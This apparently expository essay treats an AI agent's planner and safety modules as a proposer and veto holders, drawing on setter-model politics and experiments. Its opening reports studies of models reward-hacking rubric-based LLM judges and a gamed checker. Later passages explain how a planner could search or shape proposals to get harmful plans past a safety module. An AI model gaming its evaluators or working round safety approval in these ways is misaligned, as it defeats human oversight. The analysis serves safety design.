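Newer experiments replace the single score with a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks. This is closer to how an approver might examine a plan. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini awarding the points. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of 1,000 difficult health questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined,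 while the training judge's score climbed to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

The trained model learned to write answers around templates, with repeated headers and lists that satisfied generic criteria such as "well-organized" but added little content. Removing a random half of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick always earned points, reduced the drop on science from 21.5 points to 16.4.

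Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a weak evaluator with a strong one in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model against each and had three leading models check the results. At every checkpoint, they identified the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit and counted how many of these credits all three checkers rejected.

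| Evaluator used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | 39% rising to 65% | 63% rising to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The weak evaluator produced about seven times as many wrong credits, but both evaluators made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, implied something it should have stated, or made a different claim on the right topic. A module checking a plan against a list of safety conditions could easily make the same mistakes.

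A better evaluator solved only part of the problem. Judges preferred the model trained against the strong evaluator when they used the rubric, but they preferred the original model when they compared the answers without it. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant, because the rubrics mostly rewarded including things. An approver can therefore apply its criteria accurately and still approve worse proposals if the criteria leave something out.

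These experiments show how a system changes when its reward depends on an evaluator's verdicts. None of them includes a default or a veto, so applying their results to a planner that learns from its approvers' votes is an inference. The inference seems natural because a yes-or-no vote is a simple kind of score.

### Can approvers learn from the proposals they see?

An approver can also learn from a plan that goes wrong after it passes it, and refuse similar plans later. A Thought Assessor in the brain hypothesis can likewise compare its prediction of something sweet with what actually arrives. After reviewing thousands of proposals, an approver might have learned the planner's habits well.

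Gao and colleagues' analysis supports this only in part. Their scaling law implies, under simplifying assumptions, that retraining the evaluator on new feedback would slow the growth of the gap between its score and true quality, but that each round would help less than the one before. They didn't test repeated retraining experimentally. The search calculation suggests why improvement alone may not be enough. If the safety module halves its error rate to 0.5 percent, the planner can keep its 63 percent chance of finding a bad plan that passes by searching 200 bad plans instead of 100.

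The approver also needs some way to find out that it was wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study a model trained on the verdicts of a fixed automatic checker that accepts every correct answer and some incorrect ones. They compare a case in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are wrong. The checker gives the same verdicts in both, so the record of prompts, answers and verdicts is the same too. Nobody can tell from that record alone whether there are mistakes or, if there are known to be some, which answers they are. No adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted mistakes without also losing correct answers.

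In the paper's experiment, a small language model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of training, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

Independent audits fixed most of this. Moya and colleagues checked whether some accepted answers were actually correct and used the results to steer training away from the wrong ones. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2 percent of the final answers were correct, compared with 95.2 percent when they audited a random quarter. The audits worked because they added information the checker didn't have. The method's guarantee assumes that the audits cover, or at least represent, the kinds of mistakes the model makes.

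When a module inside an agent approves a plan, the outcome can serve as an audit if any harm is visible. A safety module will find out that a plan broke a glass, but perhaps not that it exposed someone to a little solvent every day. The module gets no such evidence about plans it refused, because the robot never carries them out. If it wrongly refuses a harmless kind of plan, nothing corrects the mistake.

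What the approver learns also depends on what the planner sends. If the planner stops proposing a kind of plan, the approver gets no more evidence about it, and if the planner moves on to a new kind, the approver faces cases it hasn't learned from. Auditing only accepted proposals doesn't remove this limit. In the juice example, a safety module that didn't already know about slow mopping could audit every quick mopping the planner ever proposed and still not learn that there was a better option.

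## Do proposers in practice get as much as the theory predicts?

The setter model predicts that a proposer gets more when the default is worse for the members. Evidence from school budgets, spending bills and laboratory games mostly supports this. The model also predicts that the proposer gets everything the members will concede and never loses a vote. Real proposers often get less, and they lose many votes.

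### Oregon's school budgets

Oregon suited a test because the law tied each school district's default to its 1916 tax base, which was set without regard to the voters of the 1970s. Ladha and colleagues studied 111 districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. They estimated how the amount a board requested depended on residents' income, the tax cost of school spending, the number of students per family and the default.

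The default mattered most where it was too low to keep the schools open. The estimated threshold was about $211 per student, while the average board proposed to spend $957. Boards with defaults just below $211 asked for about 14 percent more than boards with defaults just above it. The threat of closure was real, since failed votes had, in rare cases, closed schools in some districts for several months.

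Above $211, the basic model does worse. It predicts that a higher default leads to a smaller budget, as long as the default is below what the median voter wants. In Oregon, a 10 percent higher default went with a proposal almost 2 percent higher. Romer and Rosenthal's later version, in which the board doesn't know who will turn out to vote, allows a higher default to either raise or lower the budget, so this isn't a refutation. But the estimates support an effect from the threat of closed schools much better than a smooth relationship between defaults and budgets. They imply that a board with a default of about $430 would ask for as much as a board with no default.

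Boards gained even more from voters overlooking state aid. The state gave districts an average of $229 per student, and voters behaved as if 97 percent of this money didn't exist. A dollar of state aid therefore raised spending by about a dollar and left local taxes unchanged, which increased proposals by roughly 30 percent. Districts would have received the aid even if the vote failed. If voters had taken it into account, nearly all the districts would have had defaults above $211, and their boards would have lost the threat of closure, because that threat depends on the default members believe in.

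In the basic model, the board knows exactly what voters will accept, so every budget passes narrowly. In Oregon, first proposals typically won about 53 percent of the vote, but 42 of the 111 failed. Of those 42 boards, 25 passed a budget on the second try, 13 on the third and 4 on the fourth, for a total of 63 defeats in 174 elections. According to the estimates, a board that asked for $50 too much per student could expect about 45 percent of the vote, so small mistakes were enough to cause a defeat.

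Boards that lost a vote usually changed their proposals very little. Of the 42 that lost the first vote, 16 asked for the same amount again, 3 asked for slightly more and 23 asked for less, but only 10 of those 23 cut their proposals by more than 2 percent. Refusing usually didn't get voters a much better offer, yet more than half of the second proposals passed. Ladha and colleagues suggest that the prospect of closed schools brought out more supporters and changed some minds. They cite a Michigan district where voters rejected a budget, then passed the same budget in a second election when more women with school-age children voted. The models of repeated offers leave this out, because they assume that voters' preferences stay the same between votes.

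A later change in the law provides a more direct test. Before 1987, many Oregon districts had a default of zero or close to it. From 1987 through 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed each district at least its previous year's spending, not adjusted for inflation. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that the safety net sharply limited the boards' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the default. Romer and Rosenthal had predicted this effect in 1978. Because the rule itself changed, permanent differences between districts are a less likely explanation.

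Some school boards push less hard than the model assumes. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 school districts in New York for the 1975–76 school year. Boards in large districts behaved more as if they wanted the biggest possible budget, while boards in small districts made proposals closer to what the median voter wanted. One possible reason is that board members in small towns share their neighbors' tastes, or have to face them in daily life.

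Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, studied Oregon districts that held referendums between 1981 and 1986. Spending was related to the median voter's characteristics, but school boards' and administrators' decisions also mattered. Large districts substituted state aid for local taxes, whereas in the estimates for 1971–72, aid had left local taxes unchanged.

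### A president who can only say no

In US federal spending, Congress proposes and the president holds a veto. If Congress hasn't passed an agency's annual budget by the start of the fiscal year, the agency's funding legally falls to zero. In practice, Congress passes a stopgap law. For over a century, the House Appropriations Committee has usually written these laws to the same formula, which lets the agency spend at the lower of last year's rate and the rate in the unfinished bill.

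Kiewiet and McCubbins, in *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions*, argue that the legal default of zero funding would give the committee enormous power if the threat were credible. It isn't, because the committee's members don't want agencies to close either. The real default is stopgap funding, which is usually lower than what Congress wants.

This makes the president's veto lopsided. Suppose the stopgap would give an agency $90 million and the median member of Congress wants $120 million. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. The member whose vote decides an override wants $102 million, and so will accept up to $114 million.

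| President wants | President accepts up to | Congress passes |
|---|---|---|
| $140 million | $190 million | $120 million |
| $110 million | $130 million | $120 million |
| $103 million | $116 million | $116 million |
| $95 million | $100 million | $114 million |

A president who wants $140 million can only choose between $120 million and $90 million, so the veto is useless. A president who wants $103 million can credibly refuse anything above $116 million, which lowers the amount in the bill. If the president wants even less, Congress can override a veto and pass $114 million.

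Kiewiet and McCubbins tested this on 1,230 yearly budgets from 43 federal agencies, covering fiscal 1948 to 1979. They used the president's budget request to measure what the president wanted. A 10 percent higher request was associated with about 10 percent more money for the agency when the president wanted less than Congress, but with less than 5 percent more when the president wanted more than Congress.

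By contrast, Congress's own circumstances had a clear effect on how much agencies got only when the president wanted more than Congress did. In those cases, agencies got about 3 percent more in election years, and they also got more when unemployment was high or Democrats held more seats.

The veto record fits too. Presidents vetoed 18 spending bills in those years, none of them for spending too little. The closest case was Jimmy Carter's veto of a 1978 public works bill that cost less than he had requested, but he argued that the dozens of new projects it started would cost more in the long run.

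The results are uncertain partly because Kiewiet and McCubbins did not observe what Congress wanted. They inferred who wanted more from whether the request was above or below the final budget, and sorting cases by their outcome can by itself create a difference between the groups. To avoid this, they replaced the sorted cases with predicted probabilities, and those predictions were right 79 percent of the time. They also had to estimate the requests from other variables, and the estimates correlated with the actual requests at only about 0.4.

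The model also predicts that a president who wants more than Congress does should have no influence, but the estimated influence was well above zero. Presidents have other ways to persuade Congress, and each bill covers many agencies, which leaves room for trades.

Ronald Reagan wanted less domestic spending than Congress did and more defense spending. The veto helped him only with domestic spending, much of which he held down. Congress granted nearly all of the 26 percent defense increase he sought for fiscal 1982, but when he asked for 17 percent for fiscal 1986, it approved 1 percent.

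### Committees in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can avoid the biggest weakness of the field studies, because paying participants according to the outcome lets the experimenter know what they want.

A well-known experiment, reported in Plott and Levine's *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), began with a real decision. Plott and Levine belonged to a large flying club that had to choose a fleet of aircraft. Discussion had cut the options from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and opinions were strong and divided. The club was to decide by majority vote in a single meeting, and Plott and Levine had a chance to shape the agenda.

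Their agenda worked by having the club choose between groups of options. To see why the grouping matters, suppose three members rank fleets A, B and C. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Each votes for the group that contains their favorite.

| First vote | Second vote | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A or B, against C | A against B | A |
| A or C, against B | A against C | C |
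| B or C, against A | B against C | B |

The person who groups the options determines the winner. People could also vote against the group that contains their least favorite option, and Plott and Levine's theory assumes each voter follows one of several such rules with some probability. Their laboratory experiments indicated that the club's decision was not an accident. They concluded that controlling the agenda is enough to control a group's decision in some circumstances, though they didn't know how broad those circumstances are. The club decided by majority, so the experiments don't show what happens when everyone has a veto.

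*Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules* (Kormendi and Plott 1980) compared committees under simple majority rule with committees under a closed rule, which restricts amendments. Under both rules, the core predicted choices fairly well. The core is the set of options that no group with the power to change the decision would agree to replace. When every member has a veto, the core is the gridlock interval, which runs from 4 to 10 for a member at 4 and a proposer at 10. Outcomes of 5 and 8 are both in this core, so we can learn little from a good fit about how much the proposer gained.

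Eavey and Miller tested whether proposers get what the theory predicts in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control: Imposition or Bargaining?* (1984). Under imposition, a proposer with sole control of the agenda picks the option it likes best among those that can pass, as in the setter model. Under bargaining, the proposer has influence but has to make concessions that the voting rule doesn't require. Their experiments supported bargaining.

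Committees may also tolerate a manipulative proposer if it returns favors. In Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, laboratory committees voted on a known series of proposals, one after another. Members traded votes in ways that favored early proposals, even when a chair had set the order to suit herself. They punished such chairs only weakly, because chairs repaid support more often than ordinary members did.

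### Why a member might refuse a good offer

The ultimatum game is closer to the setter model than these committees are, because the responder has a veto and a refusal leaves both players with nothing. In the Cologne experiment that Osborne describes, proposers asked for about two-thirds of the money but took home only about half because some responders refused.

A member can lose even less by refusing a proposal in the setter model. Suppose the default is 0, the member's ideal point is 4 and the proposer's is 10.

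| Offer | What the member loses by refusing | What the proposer loses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 7.9 | 0.1 | 7.9 |

The closer the proposer gets to the limit of 8, the less the member loses by refusing and the more the proposer loses. A proposer that tries to take everything therefore succeeds only if the member won't give up even a tenth of a unit in protest.

One such point is fairness. Suppose the member dislikes the proposer gaining more than it does, and each unit of the gap bothers it half as much as losing a unit itself. An offer of 6 gives the member a gain of 2 and the proposer a gain of 6. The gap of 4 cancels the member's gain, so 6 is now the most it will accept. If each unit of the gap bothered it as much as losing a unit itself, the limit would be about 5.3.

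A member might also refuse an offer in order to build a reputation. If it expects ten similar votes, refusing an offer of 7 in the first leaves it 1 unit worse off. If this persuades the proposer to offer 5 in the other nine, the member gains 2 units each time, or 18 in total. This works only if the proposer remembers the refusal and takes it as a sign of how the member will vote later. A proposer that knows there are ten votes and that the member cares only about outcomes would expect it to give in on the tenth, and by the same reasoning on every earlier one.

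The third reason is commitment, as when a union leader promises workers not to settle for less than a certain amount. If a member has bound itself to refuse anything above 5 and the proposer doesn't know or believe this, the proposer will offer more than 5, the member will veto it, and both will end up with the default.

Oregon's voters may have had any of these reasons, and many simply wanted a smaller budget. We can't tell from referendum results which reasons voters had, so the high rate of defeats doesn't show that they were punishing their boards.

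### Why a member might not use its veto

Members also let through proposals they like less than the default, which helps the proposer. The setter model assumes that members lose nothing by vetoing, but diplomats who block an agreement can damage relationships they need later.

van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026), in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, model groups that decide by consensus, where a proposal passes if nobody blocks it. Each member can support a proposal, stand aside or veto it. Taking any public position has a cost, a veto has an extra cost, and the member gets some benefit from the group reaching a decision at all. In one of their illustrations, these are worth 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, so a member will block only a proposal that it dislikes by more than 1.25.

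If a veto would also cost the member 1 point of future cooperation, the responses are as follows.

| How much the member likes the proposal | Response |
|---|---|
| More than 0.5 | Supports it |
| Between 0 and 0.5 | Stands aside, because speaking up isn't worth the trouble |
| Between −1.25 and 0 | Stands aside, because a veto costs too much now |
| Between −2.25 and −1.25 | Stands aside, because a veto costs too much later |
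| Below −2.25 | Vetoes it |

A proposal can therefore pass without anyone supporting it. The member least willing to let proposals through sets the limit on what passes, regardless of how many members oppose a proposal. In the robot example, a planner facing members like these could pass proposals that both modules score below the default.

In this model, a proposal can pass in one group and fail in another even when the two groups have identical preferences. Suppose two members take turns proposing, and each values the next round at 80 percent of the current one. Vetoing lowers a member's payoff by 0.5. The proposer can make either a token proposal that does nothing or a demanding one that lowers the responder's payoff by 0.7 and raises the proposer's by 0.7.

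If both members expect a veto to end all real cooperation, the responder accepts the demanding proposal. It loses 0.7 now but will gain 0.7 in the next round, when it proposes, and the two keep alternating. Its total loss is about 0.39, which is less than the 0.5 it would lose by vetoing. If neither member expects a veto to change anything later, the responder vetoes, because accepting would lose it 0.7 and vetoing only 0.5, so only the token proposal can pass.

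If the proposer can soften its demands, the threat behind the first outcome is no longer credible. After a veto, the members are supposed to pass only token proposals. But the proposer could then offer something that costs the responder 0.5, which the responder would accept, and both would know this in advance. The group can still pass an agreement worth 0.5 every round, but the proposer gets less.

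Members may also fail to veto because each hopes that another will, a problem game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose every member would lose 3 points if a proposal passed, and a single veto would stop it, but the member who casts the veto loses 1 point. A member alone would always veto. If there are several members and they all behave alike, each must be indifferent between vetoing and waiting, which requires a one-in-three chance that nobody else vetoes.

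| Members with a veto | Chance that the bad proposal passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 3 | 19% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 30% |

Giving more members a veto makes the bad proposal more likely to pass, the opposite of what happens when vetoes are free. The problem disappears if everyone knows whose job it is to object. It also disappears if members vote in turn and can see earlier votes, since the last member will veto if nobody else has.

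### Consensus in Antarctica

The states that govern Antarctica by treaty have decided by consensus for more than sixty years, and any voting state present can block a measure. Each can also make proposals, so there is no single proposer, but the record shows how proposers behave when everyone has a veto.

van Elteren and Kleshnina compared 366 proposals made since 1991. Of 276 proposals to revise an existing arrangement, 80 percent led to an adopted measure at the same meeting, compared with 38 percent of the 90 proposals for something new. The gap shrinks from 42 percentage points to 28 after adjusting for the period, the subject and the route through the meeting. When the count includes measures adopted within two meetings, the adjusted gap is about 10 points and some ways of coding the data leave it indistinguishable from zero. Delay explains much of the difference.

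Revisions may pass easily because they go only a little further than what members have already accepted. But many revisions are scheduled reviews, and any theory would predict that those pass easily.

Proposers have retreated in individual cases. In 2022, China and Russia objected to a US-backed plan to expand two protected marine areas. The plan passed after the United States went back to the original boundaries and set the top of the protected zone 20 meters below the surface. A proposal to protect the Ross Sea, first made in 2012, passed in 2016 after several revisions to meet Chinese and Russian concerns. A retreat isn't always enough, since a plan for East Antarctica was still a draft ten years after its backers had cut it from seven areas to three by 2015.

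A single member can hold up a proposal that everyone else supports. In 2022, all but one member of the Antarctic Treaty's environmental committee backed special protection for the emperor penguin, and the proposal stalled. In 2025, China still opposed protecting the species but co-sponsored a revised plan for one penguin colony.

Since members don't have to explain why they stood aside, these records can't show how many of them disliked what passed. A log of an agent's approvals would have the same limitation if the modules could abstain or if refusing had a downside for them.

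### Trained members

In Ali's bargaining experiment, a proposer made offers directly to veto holders, and all of them were copies of a language model. The veto holders rejected 83 of 120 offers, whereas the setter model predicts they would reject none.

Proposers in Ali's games fell short because they asked for too much, whereas those in Cologne fell short because students turned down money when the alternative was nothing. The members in Ali's games voted as the setter model predicts, since the only vetoes came from representatives whose groups would have lost points. Nobody refused any of the 37 plans that benefited everyone, but with so few cases, the true refusal rate could plausibly be as high as about 8 percent. These plans were also a milder test than the ultimatum game if they divided the gains fairly evenly.

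A proposer that had checked each plan against the fallback before offering it would have avoided nearly all of these vetoes. If this result holds more generally, the proposer's losses could shrink quickly as models improve, whereas human responders' dislike of lopsided offers would be harder to eliminate.

van Elteren and Kleshnina also tested trained agents, though theirs are much simpler than language models. Each one keeps a running estimate of how well every action has paid and tends to choose the best. Two of these learners took turns making either a modest or a demanding proposal. A veto led to a round of revision or to a period of punishment, and the researchers trained 1,000 pairs for 2 million rounds at each setting.

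When the expected future was long and the learners began with no expectations about payoffs, 95 percent of the final rounds ended in agreement. In 89 percent of pairs, neither learner could gain by changing its behavior in the situations that normally came up. This was true of only 0.3 percent of pairs across all situations, including disputes and others the learners rarely met. Punishment made up 0.1 percent of the final training rounds, so the learners had hardly practiced it.

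Disputes then made the learners less willing to refuse. The researchers checked whether each learner, during punishment, would veto the proposal it would make itself as proposer. After 100 disputes, 19 percent would, compared with 39 percent of similar learners with no imposed disputes. The change didn't show up in the voting record, because the share of rounds that passed with someone standing aside was about 84 percent in both groups. The decline largely disappeared when learners began training with high expected payoffs, and 38 to 39 percent of those pairs passed the full check.

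Applying this human evidence to modules inside one agent is an inference, but some parts look more likely to carry over than others. The effect of a bad default should carry over to any module that scores outcomes, because it depends only on comparing them. The effect of a misjudged default should carry over too. A safety module that wrongly predicts the robot will stall in the road after a refusal is like an Oregon voter who doesn't know about state aid.

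A planner would avoid some of the limits on Oregon's school boards. Modules always vote, so the planner doesn't have to predict turnout, and it can often test a draft on a copy of the module that will vote on it. A planner facing modules that compare scores could therefore come closer to the theoretical maximum than a school board did. Modules also have no sense of fairness unless training gives them one. A language model might pick it up from human writing, but a module that checks injury risk would not.

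Whether a module would hold back its veto depends on how its designers trained it. A simple scoring module loses nothing by vetoing, so neither the fear of later consequences nor the volunteer's dilemma applies to it. But designers might reward every module when the agent finishes a task, to keep the agent from refusing to do anything. A module would then lose some reward each time it vetoed, much as a diplomat loses goodwill. A safety module trained this way could learn to accept plans that it scores slightly below the default, and the planner would get more than the setter model allows.

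## Which designs reduce the proposer's power, and what do they cost?

A designer who wants the other modules to share the planner's gains has to change the procedure. The remedies are easiest to compare using the earlier example with members at 4 and 6, a planner at 10 and a default of 0. If all three must agree and only the planner proposes, the outcome is 8. Compared with the default, this is 8 units closer to the planner's ideal point and 4 units closer to that of the member at 6, while the member at 4 gains nothing.

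Most research on these remedies concerns committees of people, often under majority rule, so applying it to this example or to modules is an inference.

### Sharing the right to propose

If a random draw decides which of the three makes the only offer, the member at 4 would offer 4, the member at 6 would offer 6 and the planner would offer 8. Each offer would pass, so the average outcome would be 6. The member at 4 now gains 2 on average, but the draw is wasteful because a guaranteed outcome of 6 would raise the average gain of the member at 6 from 4.7 to 6 and leave the other two just as well off.

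Drawing a proposer a second time removes the waste. Suppose that refusing the first offer leads to a new draw and one final offer. The member at 4 can then expect a gain of 2 from refusing, so it turns down anything above 6. The planner can expect a gain of 6, so it turns down anything below 6, and only an offer of 6 can pass in the first round. The second round helps the members here only because the proposer may change.

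David Baron and John Ferejohn built the standard model of random proposers in 1989. In *Bargaining in Legislatures* (2002), Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer tested it with groups of five people dividing $25. A random draw picked the proposer, three votes passed a proposal, and each failed round cut the money by 20 percent. Before a draw, each person can expect $5 on average, so rejecting a proposal is worth 80 percent of that, or $4. In theory, the proposer gives two people $4 each and keeps $17. If all five had to agree, the proposer would have to give four people $4 each and keep $9. A permanent sole proposer could keep almost all of the $25 under either rule, because nobody else would ever get a turn.

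The people in the experiment shared more evenly than the theory predicts. In the accepted proposals, proposers kept $8.30 on average and the next-highest share averaged $6.62. Voters rejected every first-round share below $4.

Taking turns is an alternative to drawing lots. In *Recognition without Replacement in Legislative Bargaining*, a proposer whose offer fails can't propose again until everyone else has had a turn. This leaves the proposer with a smaller share than in Baron and Ferejohn's model. But a known order can be exploited if the number of rounds is fixed. In the example, a planner with the last turn can refuse everything below 8 until then.

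Under majority rule, a known order of proposers can favor whoever goes first. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Alice, Bob and Carol take turns proposing how to split a dollar, and two votes pass a proposal. If all three proposals fail, each person gets a fallback payment, which is 20 cents for Alice and 30 for Bob. In the last round, Carol would buy Alice's vote for 20 cents and keep 80. Bob can therefore buy Alice's vote for 20 cents one round earlier and leave Carol with nothing. Alice, who goes first, can then keep the whole dollar, because Carol has nothing to lose by agreeing.

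In laboratory games with three rounds, first proposers got less than half the money on average, and knowing the order of proposers in advance made no difference. Students found it hard to tell who was in a weak position, and voters gave more weight to fairness in longer games. Modules that can calculate several rounds ahead would lack this accidental protection against the proposer.

*Voting with Random Proposers* (Gersbach and Valkanova, 2024) studies a version in which the winner of each vote becomes the default for the next, and only the last winner takes effect. The options lie on a line and a majority decides. A proposer who asks for too much early risks the next proposer pulling the outcome to the other side of the median. Most proposers therefore offer the median voter's favorite immediately (6 in the example).

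The main drawback of sharing the right to propose is that some modules are bad at making plans. Designers usually give one module this right because it can write plans and the others can only score them. A safety module could have the planner write the safest plan it can find whenever the draw favors safety, but the planner would then be serving a competing module's goal and might do it badly.

### Proposal rights against veto rights

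McCarty (2000), in *Proposal rights, veto rights, and political bargaining*, examines whether a designer gives a module more by granting it a veto or a chance to propose. According to graduate students' notes archived as Wikisum's *McCarty*, a veto is worth more to patient players, loses value when many players hold one, and stops mattering when the right to propose is concentrated enough.

For example, three players divide a dollar, and each is equally likely to propose. A proposal needs two votes to pass, including one from the only player with a veto.

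| Value of a dollar agreed one round later | Average share of the veto holder |
|---|---|
| 0 cents | 33% |
| 50 cents | 43% |
| 80 cents | 60% |
| 90 cents | 73% |

The veto holder can wait for its own turn to propose, so its share rises as it loses less by waiting. If another player made every proposal, the veto holder would get nothing, however patient it was.

*Proposal Rights and Political Power* (Kalandrakis 2004) proves much more generally that, when players divide a fixed sum, any division of the expected gains can be reached by choosing how often each player proposes. This holds for any degree of patience and any voting rule under which a passing proposal still passes when it gains supporters. In one example, a dictator can pass any proposal alone and is more patient than the other two players, but can expect only a ninth of the total if it proposes about 3 percent of the time.

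Designers can therefore adjust the outcome by changing each module's chance of proposing. Suppose only the planner and the member at 4 take part, and each refusal carries a 10 percent risk that talks end at the default. If the planner makes every offer, the outcome is 8. If it makes 90 percent of them, the average is 7.2, and at 60 percent it is 4.8. But somebody has to set these chances. Kalandrakis's theorem gives designers a way to balance an agent's modules, but it also means that a planner able to influence the draw could undo any balance the vetoes were supposed to provide.

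### Letting a rule choose

A designer could replace the proposer's choice with a fixed formula, such as choosing the option with the largest Nash product, which is the parties' gains over the default multiplied together. For an outcome x between 4 and 6, the member at 4 gains 8 − x and the other two gain x each. The product x²(8 − x) is largest at x = 16/3, or about 5.33.

| Method | Outcome | Gain of the member at 4 | Gain of the member at 6 | Gain of the planner |
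|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone proposes | 8 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Random party makes one offer | 4, 6 or 8 | 2 on average | 4.7 on average | 6 on average |
| Largest sum of gains | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Largest product of gains | 5.33 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Largest minimum gain | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The product is zero if any module gains nothing, so the rule avoids the planner's favorite offer of 8. The rule's choice also doesn't depend on the units each module uses for its scores. In the juice example, slow mopping has a product of 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 and a sum of 9, while quick mopping has a product of 5 × 1 × 1 = 5 and a sum of 7. If the planner multiplied all its scores by 10, quick mopping would have the larger sum, 52 against 27, but slow mopping would still have the larger product, 240 against 50.

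Choosing the proposer at random can produce the same outcome. Suppose all three parties in the example are equally likely to propose, and each refusal has a 10 percent chance of ending talks at the default. The member at 4 then offers 4.8, the other two offer 5.6, and the average offer is 5.33.

The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant made the product central to a series of essays on what he calls geometric rationality, named after the geometric mean, which multiplies numbers and takes a root instead of adding and dividing. He argues that an agent made of several parts can reasonably judge options this way. Suppose Alice and Bob each value a cake in proportion to how much of it they get. Giving either of them the whole cake has a product of zero. Flipping a coin for the cake gives each of them half a cake on average, for a product of one quarter, so the flip scores higher than either of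 its outcomes.

An ordinary utility maximizer can't have that preference, because a gamble between two equally good results is worth no more than either result. This follows from the independence axiom, under which mixing two options with the same third one doesn't change which is better. In *Coalitional agency*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo credits Garrabrant with persuasive arguments that bargaining between agents needn't respect such axioms. But after the coin lands, the loser has reason to demand another flip, so the parts of the agent must be unable to reopen the decision.

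The rule also depends on accurate scores. If the member at 4 reported an ideal point of 3, the formula would pick 4, that member's true ideal point. Adding an identical second module at 4 would also move the outcome to 4, because the formula would count the same interest twice. How a designer divides the agent into modules therefore matters as much as the formula. Designers can sometimes read a module's scoring function directly, which makes false reports harder, but training could still reward modules for exaggerating.

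Being able to move the default helps the planner less under the formula than under the setter model, but it still helps. If the planner moved the default from 0 to −2, its best offer under the setter model would rise from 8 to 10, while the outcome under the formula would rise from 5.33 to 6.

The strongest objection to the product rule is that it can only rank the options it receives. If the planner wrote the list for the juice spill and left out slow mopping, the rule would pick quick mopping, just as the planner would. Ali's bargaining experiment suggests a partial answer. A rule that put the vulnerable representative's request to a vote would have produced a good proposal in all 60 games, but Ali didn't test such a rule, and it would work only if the members knew which plans to request.

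### Making proposers give up their vote

*Propose or Vote* (Gersbach, 2025) lets every member choose between proposing and voting. If one person proposes, the proposal takes effect without a vote. If two propose, the others choose between the two proposals by majority. If more than two propose, a random draw picks two of them. If nobody proposes, the ideal point of a randomly chosen member becomes the decision.

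With members at 4, 6 and 10, there is an equilibrium in which only the member at 6 proposes, and it proposes 6. The planner would gain nothing by proposing 10, because the member at 4 would then be the only voter and would choose 6. In general, with an odd number of members on a line, the median member proposes its own ideal point and the others keep their votes.

With an even number of members, the outcome can be worse for everyone than a compromise. Suppose four members have ideal points of −4, −3, 3 and 4, and the two at the ends propose their own ideal points. The other two members split their votes, and a coin flip picks −4 or 4. All four would prefer 0 to the coin flip, because in this model a member's loss grows faster than its distance from the outcome, but none of them gains by changing its choice alone. To prevent this, Gersbach adds an artificial voter when the number of members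 is even and puts all the proposals through a series of votes.

The procedure works by letting rivals propose. Rivals who propose lose their vote, which discourages needless proposals. Taking away only the planner's vote would change nothing in the setter model, because a planner never needs to vote against its own offers. Several legislatures separate the right to propose from the right to vote. Delegates from US territories, for example, can introduce bills in the House of Representatives but can't vote on their final passage.

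This is a serious drawback for an agent whose modules hold vetoes, because a lone proposal takes effect without anyone's consent. If the default were 4, the member at 4 would end up with 6 and couldn't prevent it. The procedure also needs a median, and modules that care about different things, such as injuries, money and privacy, generally don't have one.

Majority rule creates a similar problem for Gersbach and Valkanova's random proposers. In another of Ali's tests, copies of the language model GPT-4.1 played 12 games with conflicting interests, each under two message conditions. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and each left some group worse off. Under unanimity, only 2 passed, but both benefited everyone.

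### Letting members amend the proposal

Under an open rule, members can change a proposal before the final vote, while a closed rule lets them vote only yes or no. If the planner offers 8 and one randomly chosen member can replace the offer, the member at 4 will change it to 4 and the member at 6 will change it to 6. Either change would pass, so the average outcome is 5. In the juice example, the safety module could replace quick mopping with slow mopping, and all three modules would accept.

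Whoever amends last in effect becomes the proposer, so allowing only one amendment shifts the proposer's power to the amender without removing it. Allowing more amendments spreads the power further but takes time. *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* (Britz and Gersbach, 2026) analyzes a group that divides a fixed sum by majority vote. After each proposal, a randomly chosen member either endorses it, which brings it to a vote, or replaces it with another, which uses up a round.

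A proposer could avoid delay by offering every member enough to endorse the proposal, but that would take too much from its own share. It therefore offers that much to only a few members and accepts the risk that someone else gets to amend. With 51 very patient members, the proposer keeps 27 percent, compared with 51 percent under a closed rule. It gives 7 members about 5 percent each, enough for them to endorse, and another 18 about 2 percent each, enough for them to vote yes but not to endorse. With only 7 of the 50 other members willing to endorse, agreement takes about six extra rounds on average. Baron and Ferejohn had predicted one extra round because they assumed that anyone who would amend a proposal would also vote against it.

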